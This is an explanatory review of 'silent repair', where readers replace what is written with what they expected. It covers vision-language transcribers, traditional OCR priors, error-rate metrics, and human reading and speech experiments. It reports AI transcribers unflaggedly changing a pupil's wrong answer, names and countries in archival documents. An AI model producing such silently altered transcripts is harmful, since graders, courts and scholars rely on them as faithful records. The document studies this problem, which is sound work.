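# Silent repair in reading handwriting: when AI transcribers and graders report what they expect instead of what is written

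## How expectation enters reading, and what counts as silent repair

Silent repair is a transcription error in which a reader replaces what is written with what it expected, without marking the change. A "reader" here is any person or system that turns marks into text, such as a copyist, a scanning program, or an AI model used to transcribe or grade handwriting. Most of these AI models are vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take images as input.

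*DiploMat* (Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, 2026), a test built from handwritten sums, illustrates silent repair with a pupil who writes 37 × 9 = 533. The correct product is 333, and a VLM asked only to transcribe the page writes 37 × 9 = 333, removing the pupil's mistake. If the model instead misread 533 as 583, the answer would still be wrong and the grader would still withhold the mark. Anyone who checked the arithmetic in the transcript would also notice an error and might go back to the page. After a repair, the arithmetic is correct, so no consistency check on the transcript can find the error, as Kawakatsu and Ishiyama point out. A grader who relies on the transcript awards the mark, and the pupil is unlikely to complain. The teacher, who set the sum to find out whether the pupil could multiply, never learns that the pupil has trouble with it.

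### From marks to text

Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) handles visual evidence and expectation fairly separately. *OCR Language Models with Custom Vocabularies* (Garst, Ingle and Fujii, 2023) describes a typical recogniser from Google. It cuts the image of one line of text into narrow frames. For each frame, an optical model scores every possible character by how well it fits the ink. A search then moves along the line with a list of partial transcriptions, usually the best 30, and tries to extend each with every possible next character. Each time a partial transcription gains a character, the program adds a second score from a language model, which estimates how probable that character is after the ones before it. The program outputs the transcription with the best total score.

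That second score is a prior, meaning what a reader expects before looking. Older systems applied the prior later, by running something like a spelling checker over the finished output. In both designs, the language model is a separate part, and engineers can decide how much weight to give it.

Smith (2011), in *Limits on the Application of Frequency-based Language Models to OCR*, explains that engineers tune the weight of the language model for the best average accuracy. A heavier weight would correct some embarrassing errors but make the program invent more dictionary words elsewhere. At one point in its development, the OCR program Tesseract read 8½″ as "oven" because it chose the best dictionary word it could assemble from the candidates for each character.

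Garst and colleagues measured the same trade-off on artificially degraded lines from biomedical papers. They gave the recogniser a list of 200 to 1,200 words common in that field. The share of words it got wrong fell by 11 to 14 percent overall but rose by 2 to 5 percent for words not on the list. In one line, the recogniser changed a correct "normal" to "formal".

Removing the language model does not entirely remove the prior. In *Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR*, Sabir, Rawls and Natarajan (2018) trained a neural network only on images of English sentences and their transcriptions, then tested it on sentences from *Wuthering Heights*, once as written and once with the letters shuffled. Shuffling raised the share of wrong characters from 0.5% to 2.9% in one typeface, but only from 2.4% to 2.6% in another. Further tests indicated that the network had learned to use up to five characters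 of context. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) therefore go a little too far in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* when they say that traditional OCR has "essentially none" of the language prior, because it does have a short-range one.

A VLM has a long-range one, and it sits in the same network that produces the text. Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin (2026), in *LightOnOCR*, give a plain account of a small model of this type:

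1. A vision encoder turns patches of the page image into lists of numbers.
2. A projector merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one "visual token" and converts it into a form that a language model can take as input.
3. A decoder writes the transcription one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol.

The decoder starts life as Qwen3, a general language model that already contains a great deal about which words and symbols follow which. Training on page images then adjusts it to predict each next token of the transcription. In symbols, the probability of a whole transcription *t* is a product over its tokens:

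P(*t* | image) = P(*t*₁ | image) × P(*t*₂ | image, *t*₁) × P(*t*₃ | image, *t*₁, *t*₂) × …

Every factor depends on both the image and the text so far. When the decoder reaches the first digit of the pupil's answer, it has already written "37 × 9 =", and both that string and the shape of the digit affect what it writes next. The model has no separate language score that an engineer could turn down. The training data can add to the problem. Most of the model's example transcriptions came from a larger VLM, so wherever the larger model had silently repaired a page, training would have rewarded the smaller one for doing the same.

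*LinguDistill* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the strength of the prior matters. It compares a small VLM with a version retrained to recover more of its language ability. On 50 images of meaningless letter strings, the original failed on 4 and the retrained version failed on 11, reading PEAEC as "peace", for example. The numbers are small and not every failure was a repair (the string "eeorGg" came out as "gg"), but the difference is in the expected direction.

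### What an ideal reader would do

None of this makes the use of context a fault. People read letters better inside words than alone, and a reader who ignored context would throw information away. Bayes' rule gives the right amount. For a digit that can only be a 3 or a 5:

P(3 | ink) = P(ink | 3) × P(3) / [P(ink | 3) × P(3) + P(ink | 5) × P(5)]

P(3) is the prior. P(ink | 3) is how probable these marks are if the writer meant a 3. Suppose the context favours 3 over 5 by 0.95 to 0.05, and the digit is a scrawl that fits a 5 slightly better, by 0.6 to 0.4. Then

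P(3 | ink) = (0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.38 / 0.41 ≈ 0.93.

The reader should answer 3, even though the ink taken alone looks more like a 5. Now let the pupil write neatly, so that the ink favours 5 by 0.99 to 0.01:

P(3 | ink) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 0.16.

The reader should answer 5. The best answer switches to 5 when the ink favours 5 by 19 to 1, which exactly cancels the prior. An ideal reader therefore repairs mainly unclear marks and copies clear ones, however odd they are.

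Two things can spoil this. One is too much weight on the prior. The OCR model that Smith analyses picks the word with the lowest cost, where

cost = −*w*₁ ln P(word) − *w*₂ × (sum of ln P(shape) over the characters).

With both weights at 1, this is in effect Bayes' rule in logarithms. Doubling *w*₁ raises the odds from context from 19:1 to 361:1, which is enough for even the neat 5 to be read as a 3, with a probability of about 0.78.

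The other is the wrong prior. The 0.95 has to describe what pupils write, and pupils get sums wrong. A model that has encountered 37 × 9 mostly in correct sums will assign 333 a much higher probability than a teacher marking a weak class would. Given that prior, it is reasonable for the model to override what is on the page.

A prior helps less when the characters are easier to make out. Smith simulated this with word frequencies from Google Books. When the character classifier misread 2% of shapes, a language model based on single-word frequencies could cut the share of wrong words from 8.40% to 4.54%. When the classifier misread only 0.2%, the model could cut the share only from 0.84% to 0.65%. In the second case, a simple rule of correcting only words not in the dictionary did much better, reducing the share to 0.26%. That rule would not help the pupil, because 533 is a valid number.

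With VLMs, a mark that is clear on the page may be unclear by the time it reaches the decoder. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, studied DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses a page into relatively few visual tokens. They replaced words in English pages with absurd ones of similar shape. Precision fell by about 11 points at the strongest compression they tested and by 0.6 at the weakest. In one error, the model turned "Squeaker" into "Square". The word was cleanly printed, but the decoder may have received something closer to a scrawl.

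### Two situations and four outcomes

Two easily confused situations call for different behaviour. In the first, the evidence is missing or ambiguous. Smith gives the example of "arıd", which could be "and" with a broken n or "arid" without its dot, and the page alone cannot settle which. In the second, the evidence is clear but improbable, such as "prbolem" in crisp print or a neat 5 where the arithmetic requires a 3. Lee and colleagues use this distinction to separate their own test, which alters characters and prints them legibly, from earlier work that blurred or covered them. Bayes' rule justifies a good deal of guessing in the first situation and very little in the second. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama found that a model also made repairs in the second situation, on digits it read correctly in isolation.

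In either situation the output falls under one of four outcomes. For the pupil's 533 they look like this:

| Outcome | Example of output | What happens to the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | 533 | The grader withholds it, rightly |
| Repaired | 333 | The grader awards it, wrongly |
| Misread in another way | 583 | The grader withholds it, partly by luck |
| Flagged | "533 or 333, unclear" | A person looks at the page |

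Copying gives a faithful transcription, including any mistakes. A flag is any explicit report of doubt, such as "[illegible]" or two alternative readings. A note like "333 (the page has 533)" also counts as a flag, because the change is not silent. If a coffee stain covers half of a digit, a flag may be the only honest output.

Repairs are harder to distinguish from other misreadings than they look in the table. A reader with no knowledge of arithmetic will also sometimes write 333, because a hasty 5 can look like a 3. The output and the damage are the same, but the cause is different, and a raw count of repairs includes both kinds of error.

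Among models whose vision components work properly, *WildHandBench* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten documents, attributes 63 to 79% of reading errors to language priors, and 87 to 98% for formulas. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama object that the benchmark attributes an error to the prior whenever a language model rates the output as more probable than the correct text, without accounting for how easily the reader confuses the characters involved. A visual confusion that happened to produce more probable text would therefore be counted as an effect of the prior. The true shares may well be lower, though probably not so low that priors are only a minor cause of errors.

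### When repair is wanted

Sometimes a repair is what the user needs. Someone searching an archive for "problem" wants the page where a typist typed "prbolem". Software that reads a letter aloud to a blind person would be tiresome if it pronounced every writing mistake. Sometimes only the meaning matters, as with the name of a medicine. Garst and colleagues tested their recogniser on medicine names cropped from messy handwritten prescriptions. Using a list of medicines cut the share of words it got wrong from 47% to under 8%.

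Even so, giving the recogniser a longer list of expected names can make its output less accurate. On whole prescriptions, the overlap between the medicines on the page and those in the output, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.193 with no list to 0.271 with a list of 5,000 names. With the full list of 41,844 names, it fell to 0.178, presumably because almost any scribble resembles some medicine when there are that many to choose from.

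Other work depends on keeping the writer's mistakes. A grader needs them to grade. A court may need the exact wording of a contract, including a misspelled name. Editors of old texts compare copies by their errors, so a transcript that corrects the errors removes that evidence. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026), which tested OCR on Ancient Greek and Arabic books, warns that plausible substitutions can pass into digital editions and later scholarship as if they were faithful readings. The stakes are higher still for the records used in *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026), which are documents of the Uruguayan dictatorship from an archive of a kind that investigators use to identify victims.

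Many projects need both a faithful transcription and a corrected one. They can keep the two side by side, and producing the corrected version from the faithful one is much easier than the reverse.

### Why a low error rate can hide repairs

The usual measures of transcription quality are the character error rate (CER) and the word error rate (WER). Both compare the output with a correct reference and count the smallest number of edits that would turn one into the other:

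error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / length of the reference

Character error rate (CER) and word error rate (WER) measure errors as a share of the characters or words in the original. If a transcriber changes 37 × 9 = 533 to 37 × 9 = 333, it gets one of eight characters wrong, ignoring spaces, for a CER of 12.5%. If each number and sign counts as a word, it gets one of five words wrong, for a WER of 20%.

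Such an error barely affects the error rates for a larger batch. Suppose there are 100 sums of this length, ten of them with one wrong digit in the answer. Reader A knows no arithmetic and misreads 20 characters, each in a different number. Its CER is 20/800, or 2.5%, and its WER is 20/500, or 4%. Reader B repairs all ten wrong answers and copies everything else perfectly. Its CER is 1.25% and its WER is 2%, both half of A's. But a grader working from B's transcript finds no mistakes, while one working from A's will almost certainly find all ten, plus some false alarms that could be resolved by checking the page.

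A system can have a low character error rate (CER) and still change what a document says. On the Uruguayan documents, Gardella and colleagues found a median CER of 1.72% for the best vision-language model (VLM) and 5.74% for the best traditional system. But VLMs also replaced people's names with other names and one country with another, mostly where the text was perfectly legible. Changing María to Marta is a one-letter error, which adds only 0.05 percentage points to the CER of a 2,000-character page.

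Systems with the same score can also make different kinds of errors. On the Greek books, Karamolegkou and colleagues measured a median CER of 4.1% for both a VLM and a traditional recogniser trained on such editions. But when VLMs in their study got a word wrong, they more often produced a real word, which a proofreader skimming the transcript for nonsense would miss.

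## People reading letters in words, misprints and handwriting

People make silent repairs too, and psychologists have studied them since the nineteenth century. Their experiments on reading, together with similar ones on speech, support five predictions about readers who use context:

1. Repair is likelier when the marks are less clear.
2. It is likelier when the context allows fewer alternatives.
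3. It is likelier when the expected form is closer to the written one.
4. It is likelier when the task asks for the whole word or its meaning than when it asks for single letters.
5. The reader often does not notice the repair.

Only a few experiments found that people reported letters that were not there. Most measured how quickly or accurately people read text that contained no mistakes.

### Letters in words

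In 1886 the American psychologist James Cattell reported that people took about twice as long to read unconnected words as words that formed sentences, and about twice as long to read unconnected letters as letters that formed words. *The science of word recognition* (Larson, 2005) recounts that when Cattell showed people letters and words for only 5 to 10 milliseconds, they recognised the words more accurately than the letters, and he concluded that people read words as wholes.

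Expectation made reading faster, but so did being able to start on the next letter while still saying the last one. In a related German paper, *Ueber die Zeit der Erkennung und Benennung von Schriftzeichen, Bildern und Farben*, Cattell had people read letters aloud through a slit. When the slit was 1 cm wide, each letter stayed in view for a quarter of a second, which was also how long people took to read it. Recognising and naming a letter on its own took about a tenth of a second longer.

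Pillsbury (1897), in *The reading of words*, studied something closer to silent repair. He briefly showed people typed words with a letter missing, wrong or blurred, and they often said they had seen the whole word clearly. But their reports could not establish what they had seen, because someone who made out most of a word could work out the rest and then describe the whole word.

Gerald Reicher (1969) and Daniel Wheeler (1970) used a test in which this kind of guessing doesn't help. A word such as WORD appears for a few hundredths of a second, and then a pattern covers it. The letters D and K appear by the last position, and the observer has to say which one was there. On other trials, the D appears alone or in a jumbled string such as ORWD. People chose correctly roughly ten percentage points more often when the letter had been part of a word. Psychologists call this the word superiority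 effect.

Both D and K make a word after WOR, so an observer who saw only WOR has no reason to prefer either. If *s* is the share of trials on which the observer sees the critical letter, and the other trials are coin tosses, then

accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*) / 2

For example, if accuracy were 80% for words and 70% for single letters, *s* would be 60% for words and 40% for single letters. The 10-point gap in accuracy would then reflect a 20-point gap in how often people saw the letter.

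A subtler kind of guessing is still possible. Suppose the observer sees WOR and a curved stroke at the end. Of the common completions (D, E, K, M and N), only D has a curve, so the observer settles on D before the choice appears. After ORW, the same curve could also belong to a C, G, O or Q. An observer who settles on O and forgets the curve then has to choose at random between D and K. Here word knowledge helps people interpret partial evidence without necessarily changing how the letter looked to them.

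The effect also depends on what people are trying to do. James Johnston and James McClelland (1974) found that the advantage of words could disappear or even reverse when people concentrated on one letter position instead of the whole word. This is some of the best early support for the prediction about tasks.

In all these trials the word suggested the correct letter, so context made people more accurate. With a misprint, context would suggest the intended letter instead of the printed one.

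### The interactive activation model

McClelland and David Rumelhart (1981) proposed a mechanism in *An interactive activation model of context effects in letter perception*. Their computer model has one layer of units for strokes, one for letters in each of four positions, and one for four-letter words. Each unit has an activation, a number that rises towards 1 as evidence for that stroke, letter or word builds up. The model repeats the following steps many times:

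1. The strokes on the page excite every letter that contains them and inhibit every letter that does not.
2. Active letters excite the words that have them in that position and inhibit the other words.
3. Active words inhibit one another, so that one tends to win.
4. Active words excite their own letters. This is the feedback.

Activations also decay towards a resting level, which is slightly higher for common words than for rare ones.

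Take WOR followed by a smudged letter that fits K and R equally well. Suppose that the first three letters have reached an activation of 0.5, that K and R in the last position are both at 0.3, and that all words start from zero. In the published model, a letter excites a matching word with a weight of 0.07 and inhibits any other word with a weight of 0.04. Then

input to WORK = 0.07 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3) − 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.114

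input to WORD = 0.07 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) − 0.04 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.081

WORK is slightly ahead. There is no word WORR, so R has no comparable support. On the next round, WORK excites its letters with a weight of 0.30, which gives K an extra input of 0.30 × 0.114 ≈ 0.034. The model multiplies this by how far K can still rise (1 − 0.3), so K gains about 0.024 over R.

That is a tiny lead, but it grows. A more active K excites WORK further, WORK suppresses WORD and its other rivals, and K receives more feedback. If K eventually reaches 0.6 and R only 0.4, the model's rule for choosing a response gives

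P(K) = e^(10 × 0.6) / (e^(10 × 0.6) + e^(10 × 0.4)) ≈ 0.88

When the page clearly shows WORR, each stroke of the final R that does not belong in a K inhibits K with a weight of 0.15. WORK would need an activation of 0.5 to cancel even one of these strokes. It is unlikely to reach that level, because the final R counts against it and it competes with WORD, WORM and WORN. So the model, like an ideal reader using Bayes' rule, mostly fills in unclear letters and leaves clear ones alone.

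The model can also explain why people identify letters better in a made-up word like MAVE than in a random string. HAVE, GAVE and SAVE all become partly active and support the letters they share with MAVE.

### What readers miss

Because the model ties each letter to a position, it treats "jugde" and "jupfe" as equally similar to "judge", but people do not. Manuel Perea and Stephen Lupker (2003) found that a brief glimpse of "jugde" speeds up the recognition of "judge", while "jupfe" does not. Sally Andrews (1996) found that readers also mistook strings with two swapped letters for real words more often than they mistook other nonwords. How close a misprint is to the right form matters even to baboons, which know no language. Johannes Ziegler and colleagues (2013) trained baboons to sort four-letter strings into words and nonwords. The animals accepted more nonwords made by swapping the middle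 letters of familiar words than nonwords made by replacing those letters.

A popular email from 2003 greatly exaggerated this. It said, in scrambled words, that researchers at Cambridge had found that only the first and last letters of a word need to be in the right place. Cambridge had done no such research, and scrambling always makes reading harder. In an experiment with sentences, people read normal text at about 255 words per minute. They slowed to 189 when the swapped letters were at the ends of words and to 163 when they were at the beginnings. Swaps inside words slowed them much less.

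Understanding a misprint is also different from failing to notice it. Anyone who read that email could tell that the spelling was wrong and, with a little patience, could have copied it exactly.

The missing-letter effect is better evidence that readers overlook letters. When people circle every *t* in a passage, they miss far more in "the" than in rarer words. In one experiment they missed 62% of the *t*s in "the". Alice Healy, who studied the effect from the 1970s, attributes it to familiarity. She argues that readers identify a common word as a unit and move on before they have finished processing its letters. Asher Koriat and Seth Greenberg (1994) argue instead that words like "the" help readers set up the structure of the sentence and then become less noticeable. When the words of a passage were put in random order, people missed fewer *t*s overall but about as many in "the" as before.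 This favours the familiarity explanation, though later theories combine the two.

Better readers show a larger missing-letter effect. College students miss more letters in common function words than seven-year-olds do. Joanna Bovee and Gary Raney (2016) tested English speakers who knew little Spanish. Participants missed more letters in function words than in content words when reading English, but the pattern reversed when they read Spanish.

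Someone who overlooks the *t* in "the" would still copy the word correctly, and has not repaired anything. But a reader who hardly checks the letters of familiar words is also likely to miss a mistake in one.

Proofreaders look for such mistakes on purpose, and knowing the text can help or hurt them. Betty Ann Levy (1983) found that people caught more misspellings in a passage they had already read, presumably because they needed less effort to understand it. But Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton (1993) found that students were worse at finding errors in their own essays than in other people's. Writers have a very strong prior when they proofread their own work because they know what it is supposed to say.

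### Handwriting

Letters are harder to identify in handwriting than in print. If readers compensate with their knowledge of words, whatever makes a word easy to recognise should matter more in handwriting. Psychologists usually test this with lexical decision, a task in which people press one key for a real word and another for a made-up one. People respond faster to common words than to rare ones, a difference called the word-frequency effect.

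In two experiments by Manso De Zuniga and colleagues (1991), the effect of word frequency was 134 and 144 milliseconds for handwriting, against 89 and 99 for print. Anthony Barnhart and Stephen Goldinger extended this finding in *Interpreting chicken-scratch* (2010). Besides frequency, they tested the effects of how regularly a word is spelled, how consistently its spelling and sound match, and how easily it calls up an image. All of these mattered more in handwriting than in print. They concluded that people read handwriting with the same system as print but rely more on top-down processes, in which knowledge of words influences the reading of letters.

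Their samples were irregular and unfamiliar, so it was unclear whether the cause was handwriting in general or bad handwriting. To find out, Perea, Gil-López and colleagues (2015), in *Do handwritten words magnify lexical effects in visual word recognition?*, asked eight volunteers to write ten sentences and five judges to rate them for legibility from 1 to 5. The best writer (4.2) and the worst (2.3) then wrote out 320 Spanish words and 320 made-up ones. One group of 40 students saw print and the bad handwriting, another group of 40 saw print and the good handwriting, and a third group of 15 saw all three. The word-frequency effects were as follows:

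| Group | Print | Good handwriting | Bad handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54 ms | – | 73 ms |
| Second | 59 ms | 59 ms | – |
| Third | 42 ms | 46 ms | 63 ms |

Good handwriting slowed people in the second group by 24 milliseconds, equally for common and rare words. Only bad handwriting increased the effect of word frequency. This fits the prediction that context has more influence when the marks are less clear, although the handwriting came from only one good writer and one bad writer.

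These results do not yet show repair, which in this task would lead someone to accept a made-up word as a real one. Bad handwriting raised the rate of such errors in the first group only from 5.4% to 6.8%, and neither kind of handwriting had a reliable effect in the other groups. Some of those errors will have been slips of the finger. The share of rare words that people in the first group wrongly rejected rose more, from 5.5% to 10.8%. When these readers misjudged a badly written word, they more often rejected a real word than accepted a made-up one. However, the made-up words were not misspellings of particular words, so readers would have been less tempted to repair them than to repair a pupil's spelling mistake.

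People may also notice when a word is hard to decipher. In a brain-imaging study by Emilie Qiao and colleagues (2010), bad handwriting activated frontal and parietal areas more than good handwriting did, which suggests that readers gave it extra attention. A reader who has to make that effort has some reason to flag the word.

### Distorted words shown too briefly to decipher

Handwriting varies in slant, spacing and much else, so researchers have turned to distortions that they can control. Fernández-López, Solaja and colleagues (2024), in *Top-down feedback normalizes distortion in early visual word recognition*, used wavy letters like those in a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. They tested 240 Spanish speakers with a method called masked priming:

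1. A meaningless pattern appears for 500 milliseconds.
2. A word in lower case, the prime, appears for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for people to decipher it deliberately.
3. The target appears in clear capitals, and the person responds to it.

The prime was either the same word as the target (*mundo* before MUNDO) or an unrelated one (*silla* before MUNDO). The priming effect is the time people saved when the prime was the same word. Half the primes were clear and half were distorted.

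In the first task, people decided whether the target was a real word. In the second, they saw a reference word for 300 milliseconds before the prime and decided whether the target matched it, which they could do by comparing letters. Each person did both tasks, with different words.

| Task | Words | Priming, clear | Priming, distorted | Lost to distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word or not | Common | 32 ms | 23 ms | 9 ms |
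| Real word or not | Rare | 46 ms | 19 ms | 27 ms |
| Same or different | Common | 76 ms | 36 ms | 40 ms |
| Same or different | Rare | 74 ms | 34 ms | 40 ms |

Distortion impaired people's recognition of common words much less than rare ones, but it affected both equally when people only had to match letters. Fernández-López and colleagues conclude that units for common words become active quickly and help to clean up the distorted letters, but only in a task that requires knowledge of words.

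The result is less striking for the distorted primes alone, which saved 23 milliseconds for common words and 19 for rare ones. Most of the contrast comes from the clear primes, which saved 32 milliseconds for common words and 46 for rare ones. Common words kept a larger share of their priming when the primes were distorted, about 70% against 40% for rare words, but people already responded to common words quickly and may have had less time to save.

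### The dispute over feedback

Dennis Norris, James McQueen and Anne Cutler (2000) deny that feedback is ever needed. Their argument in *Merging information in speech recognition* is about speech, but it applies to letters too. An active word unit has already received the evidence from the letter units. Sending activation back to them adds no new evidence about which word is on the page, so it cannot make word recognition more accurate, but it can corrupt the record of the letters. In their view, information flows only upwards, and a separate decision stage combines the evidence from letters and words when a person has to respond.

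Donald Broadbent and John Morton tested related ideas in the 1960s as explanations of why people recognise common words more easily in noise. Their results mostly favoured the view that listeners need less evidence to settle on a common word, and gave less support to plain guessing.

Both theories can explain why people read the smudged letter after WOR as a K. With feedback, the K unit itself becomes more active. With a decision stage, the letter evidence stays at 1 to 1, but the word evidence favours K by, say, 19 to 1, so the person answers K with 95% confidence. The word superiority effect is therefore not evidence for one theory over the other, but the theories make different predictions about what happens before the decision. If there is feedback, knowledge of words should alter the early processing of letters, and distortion should impair the reading of common words less than that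 of rare ones. If there is no feedback, early processing should be the same for common and rare words, and word knowledge should matter only as far as the decision requires it.

Several findings count against feedback, at least in its simplest form. Many lexical decision experiments have found that poor print slows the recognition of common and rare words equally, and Perea and colleagues found the same for good handwriting. With bad handwriting, people recognized common words faster than rare ones by 42 milliseconds near the fast end of their responses and by 129 milliseconds near the slow end. A delay confined to the early encoding of letters should have shifted fast and slow responses by about the same amount, so Perea and colleagues infer that bad handwriting also affected the later decision.

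One experiment found the opposite of what feedback predicts. In *Examining Letter Detector Tolerance through Offset Letter Halves*, Perea, Romero-Ortells and colleagues (2023) cut words horizontally and slid the lower half sideways. A shift of 1 mm slowed readers by about 5 milliseconds whatever the word. A shift of 1.5 mm slowed them by 13 milliseconds for common words but only 6 for rare ones. They suggest that people may recognise common words more as wholes, which the shift disrupts, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation afterwards and that the difference was small.

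On the other side, several priming experiments have tested whether people respond faster when the prime and target have the same letter case. They did for made-up words (faster for DIUSE before DIUSE than for *diuse* before DIUSE) but not for real words, perhaps because word knowledge had already compensated for the change in shape. But people answer "yes" to real words and "no" to made-up ones, and they may reach those answers in different ways. Fernández-López and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing common words with rare ones, all of which required a "yes".

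Their experiment is the best evidence for feedback among these. The target was always in clear print, so people had no reason to puzzle over it, and the distorted prime disappeared after a twentieth of a second. But word frequency mattered only when people had to make a decision about words, which is also what we would expect if context acts at the decision stage. Anyone who holds this view would still have to explain how evidence from the prime gets into the decision about the target. Norris and Sachiko Kinoshita (2008) had already proposed that people accumulate evidence from the prime and the target as if the two were a single stimulus.

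So feedback is plausible for badly distorted words, but these experiments do not show that it is necessary. Whether it occurs affects what a person can still report after a repair. If word knowledge enters only at the decision, the evidence for the written letter may survive for a moment, and the person could report that letter if asked in time. If feedback has changed the letter evidence too, the person may give the same wrong letter when asked, and would have to look at the page again.

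## People hearing missing or indistinct speech

Researchers have removed a sound from speech and asked people whether they heard it, which is closer to silent repair than most of the reading experiments are. They have also found a way to check whether context changed what people heard or only what they answered.

### A cough in place of a sound

Warren (1970), in *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds*, recorded the sentence "The state governors met with their respective legislatures convening in the capital city". He replaced the first *s* of "legislatures" and the edges of the neighbouring sounds with a cough of the same length, 120 milliseconds. Twenty students listened to the tape, then circled the position of the cough on a typed copy of the sentence and said whether it had replaced the sounds they circled.

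Nineteen of the 20 students said that no speech sound was missing, and the other named the wrong sound. Nobody placed the cough correctly, and half the students put it outside "legislatures". When Warren used a tone instead of a cough, all 20 listeners in a new group said that no sound was missing. Even colleagues who knew what he had done to the tape heard the missing *s* as distinctly as the real sounds around it. Psychologists call this phonemic restoration. A phoneme is a speech sound that can distinguish one word from another.

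When Warren left the gap silent, listeners noticed it and did not hear the *s*. This is roughly how an ideal reader would behave. Silence is strong evidence that there was no *s*, but a loud cough provides little evidence either way, because it could hide an *s* as a coffee stain could hide a letter.

Warren and Obusek (1971), in *Speech perception and phonemic restorations*, tested whether practice or a warning would help listeners notice a missing speech sound. Each listener heard a sentence in which a cough, tone, buzz or silent gap replaced the sound. They heard it four times, the last time with the typed version in view. An answer counted as fully correct if the listener found the right place and recognised that a sound was missing. Only 1 of 560 answers was fully correct with coughs, tones and buzzes, compared with 24 of 80 with a silent gap. Twenty listeners knew from the start that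 a cough had replaced part of the sentence, but none could find the place.

The fact that listeners misplaced the cough is weaker evidence of restoration than it seems. They were just as bad at placing a short click that Warren and Obusek had added to an intact *s*, and people asked to place such sounds know that they are guessing. Listeners also said that no sound was missing, which is better evidence, but someone who was unsure might say the same because the sentence made sense.

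### Hearing a sound or only reporting it

In 1981 the American psychologist Arthur Samuel published a design that deals with this problem. As *Phonemic restoration in Alzheimer’s disease and semantic dementia* (2022) describes it, listeners heard single words in which a burst of noise either replaced a phoneme or was added to one that was still there, and they had to say which.

If people restore the missing phoneme, the two kinds of item will sound alike and they will have trouble telling them apart. If they merely like to answer "intact", they will give that answer more often for both kinds. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such choices, separates the two possibilities. Let *H* be the share of intact items that the listener calls intact (hits), and *F* the share of replaced items that the listener calls intact (false alarms). Then

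sensitivity: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

response bias: *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.69) ≈ 0.5 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. A *d′* of 0 means the listener cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. A negative *c* means the listener leans towards answering "intact".

Suppose a listener calls 69% of intact items and 31% of replaced items intact. Then *d′* = 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0 and *c* = −½ (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. Now suppose that some helpful context raises the false alarms to 50%. This could happen in two ways:

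| Invented case | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No helpful context | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Context changes the answer | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Context changes what is heard | 69% | 50% | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The last two rows have the same false alarms and can be told apart only by their hits. Warren could not make this comparison because he had no intact items with a cough over them. In the last row *c* also moves, because it is measured from the midpoint between the two kinds of item, and the replaced items now sound more like intact ones. A change in *c* therefore does not, by itself, prove that perception stayed the same.

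Samuel found that listeners were worse at telling whether a phoneme was present in real words than in made-up ones, so knowing the word lowered *d′*. A sentence that made the word predictable mainly changed listeners' bias, making them more likely to answer "intact" whether or not the phoneme was there. The first result fits several studies cited in *Phonemic restoration in developmental dyslexia* (2014), which found stronger restoration in real words and in longer words.

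Even a lower *d′* does not settle the dispute over feedback. Samuel accepts in *Knowing a Word Affects the Fundamental Perception of the Sounds Within It* (2001) that whenever people judge a phoneme, their knowledge of words could still be affecting the decision. He therefore looked for an after-effect, in which people who hear a speech sound repeatedly become less likely to hear it in an ambiguous syllable.

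Samuel took four words ending in *s*, such as "bronchitis", and four ending in *sh*, such as "abolish". He replaced the last consonant of every word with the same sound, about halfway between *s* and *sh*. Nineteen people heard the words repeatedly without having to respond to them. Between rounds, they sorted syllables that ranged from "iss" to "ish". They reported fewer "ish" syllables after the *sh* words than after the *s* words, as though they had been listening to a real *sh*. Another 20 people, who heard the words with the last consonant missing, showed no such difference.

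Psychologists disagree about the cause of this after-effect. Repetition may make the brain's detectors for a sound less sensitive, or it may shift the boundary people draw between two sounds. In either case, the same ambiguous sound had a different effect depending on the word it was in, even though nobody had asked the listeners to identify it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that knowledge of words matters only when people have to give an answer.

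A biased answer harms someone relying on a transcript as much as a changed perception does, but the two may need different remedies. Encouraging a transcriber to admit doubt could correct a biased answer, though it would do little if the transcriber clearly hears the wrong word.

### Suggested transcripts in court

Police sometimes record suspects secretly, and the recordings are often too indistinct to follow. *Acoustic injustice* (Fraser and Loakes, 2020) explains that in Australia, detectives on the case usually write the transcript. The law treats them as experts because they have listened to the recording many times. The judge tells the jurors to listen for themselves and use the transcript only as an aid.

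Helen Fraser, an Australian phonetics researcher, tested whether people can do this in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there* (2018), using one minute of a recording from a murder trial. First, 76 people transcribed it knowing almost nothing about it. She then asked 37 of them to find "Adelaide bank account", a phrase she had made up that vaguely fitted some of the syllables. The other 39 had to find "At the start we made a pact". This phrase came from the police transcript and had helped to convict the defendant, but Fraser's earlier analysis had shown it was wrong. Finally, the listeners could transcribe the recording again if they wished.

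| | Made-up phrase | Police phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it before the suggestion | 1 of 76 | 0 of 76 |
| Heard it, or thought they did, in the expected place | 37 of 37 | 11 of 39 |
| Wrote it there in the second transcript | 24 of 30 | 7 of 31 |

Fraser attributes the difference to how well each phrase fits the sounds. A quarter of the listeners had written "bank account" before she suggested anything, whereas nobody had written "pact". The made-up phrase also affected how people transcribed another part of the recording. Only 2 of 76 people had originally written "bank" when transcribing the first 15 seconds, but 11 of 30 did after looking for the Adelaide bank account.

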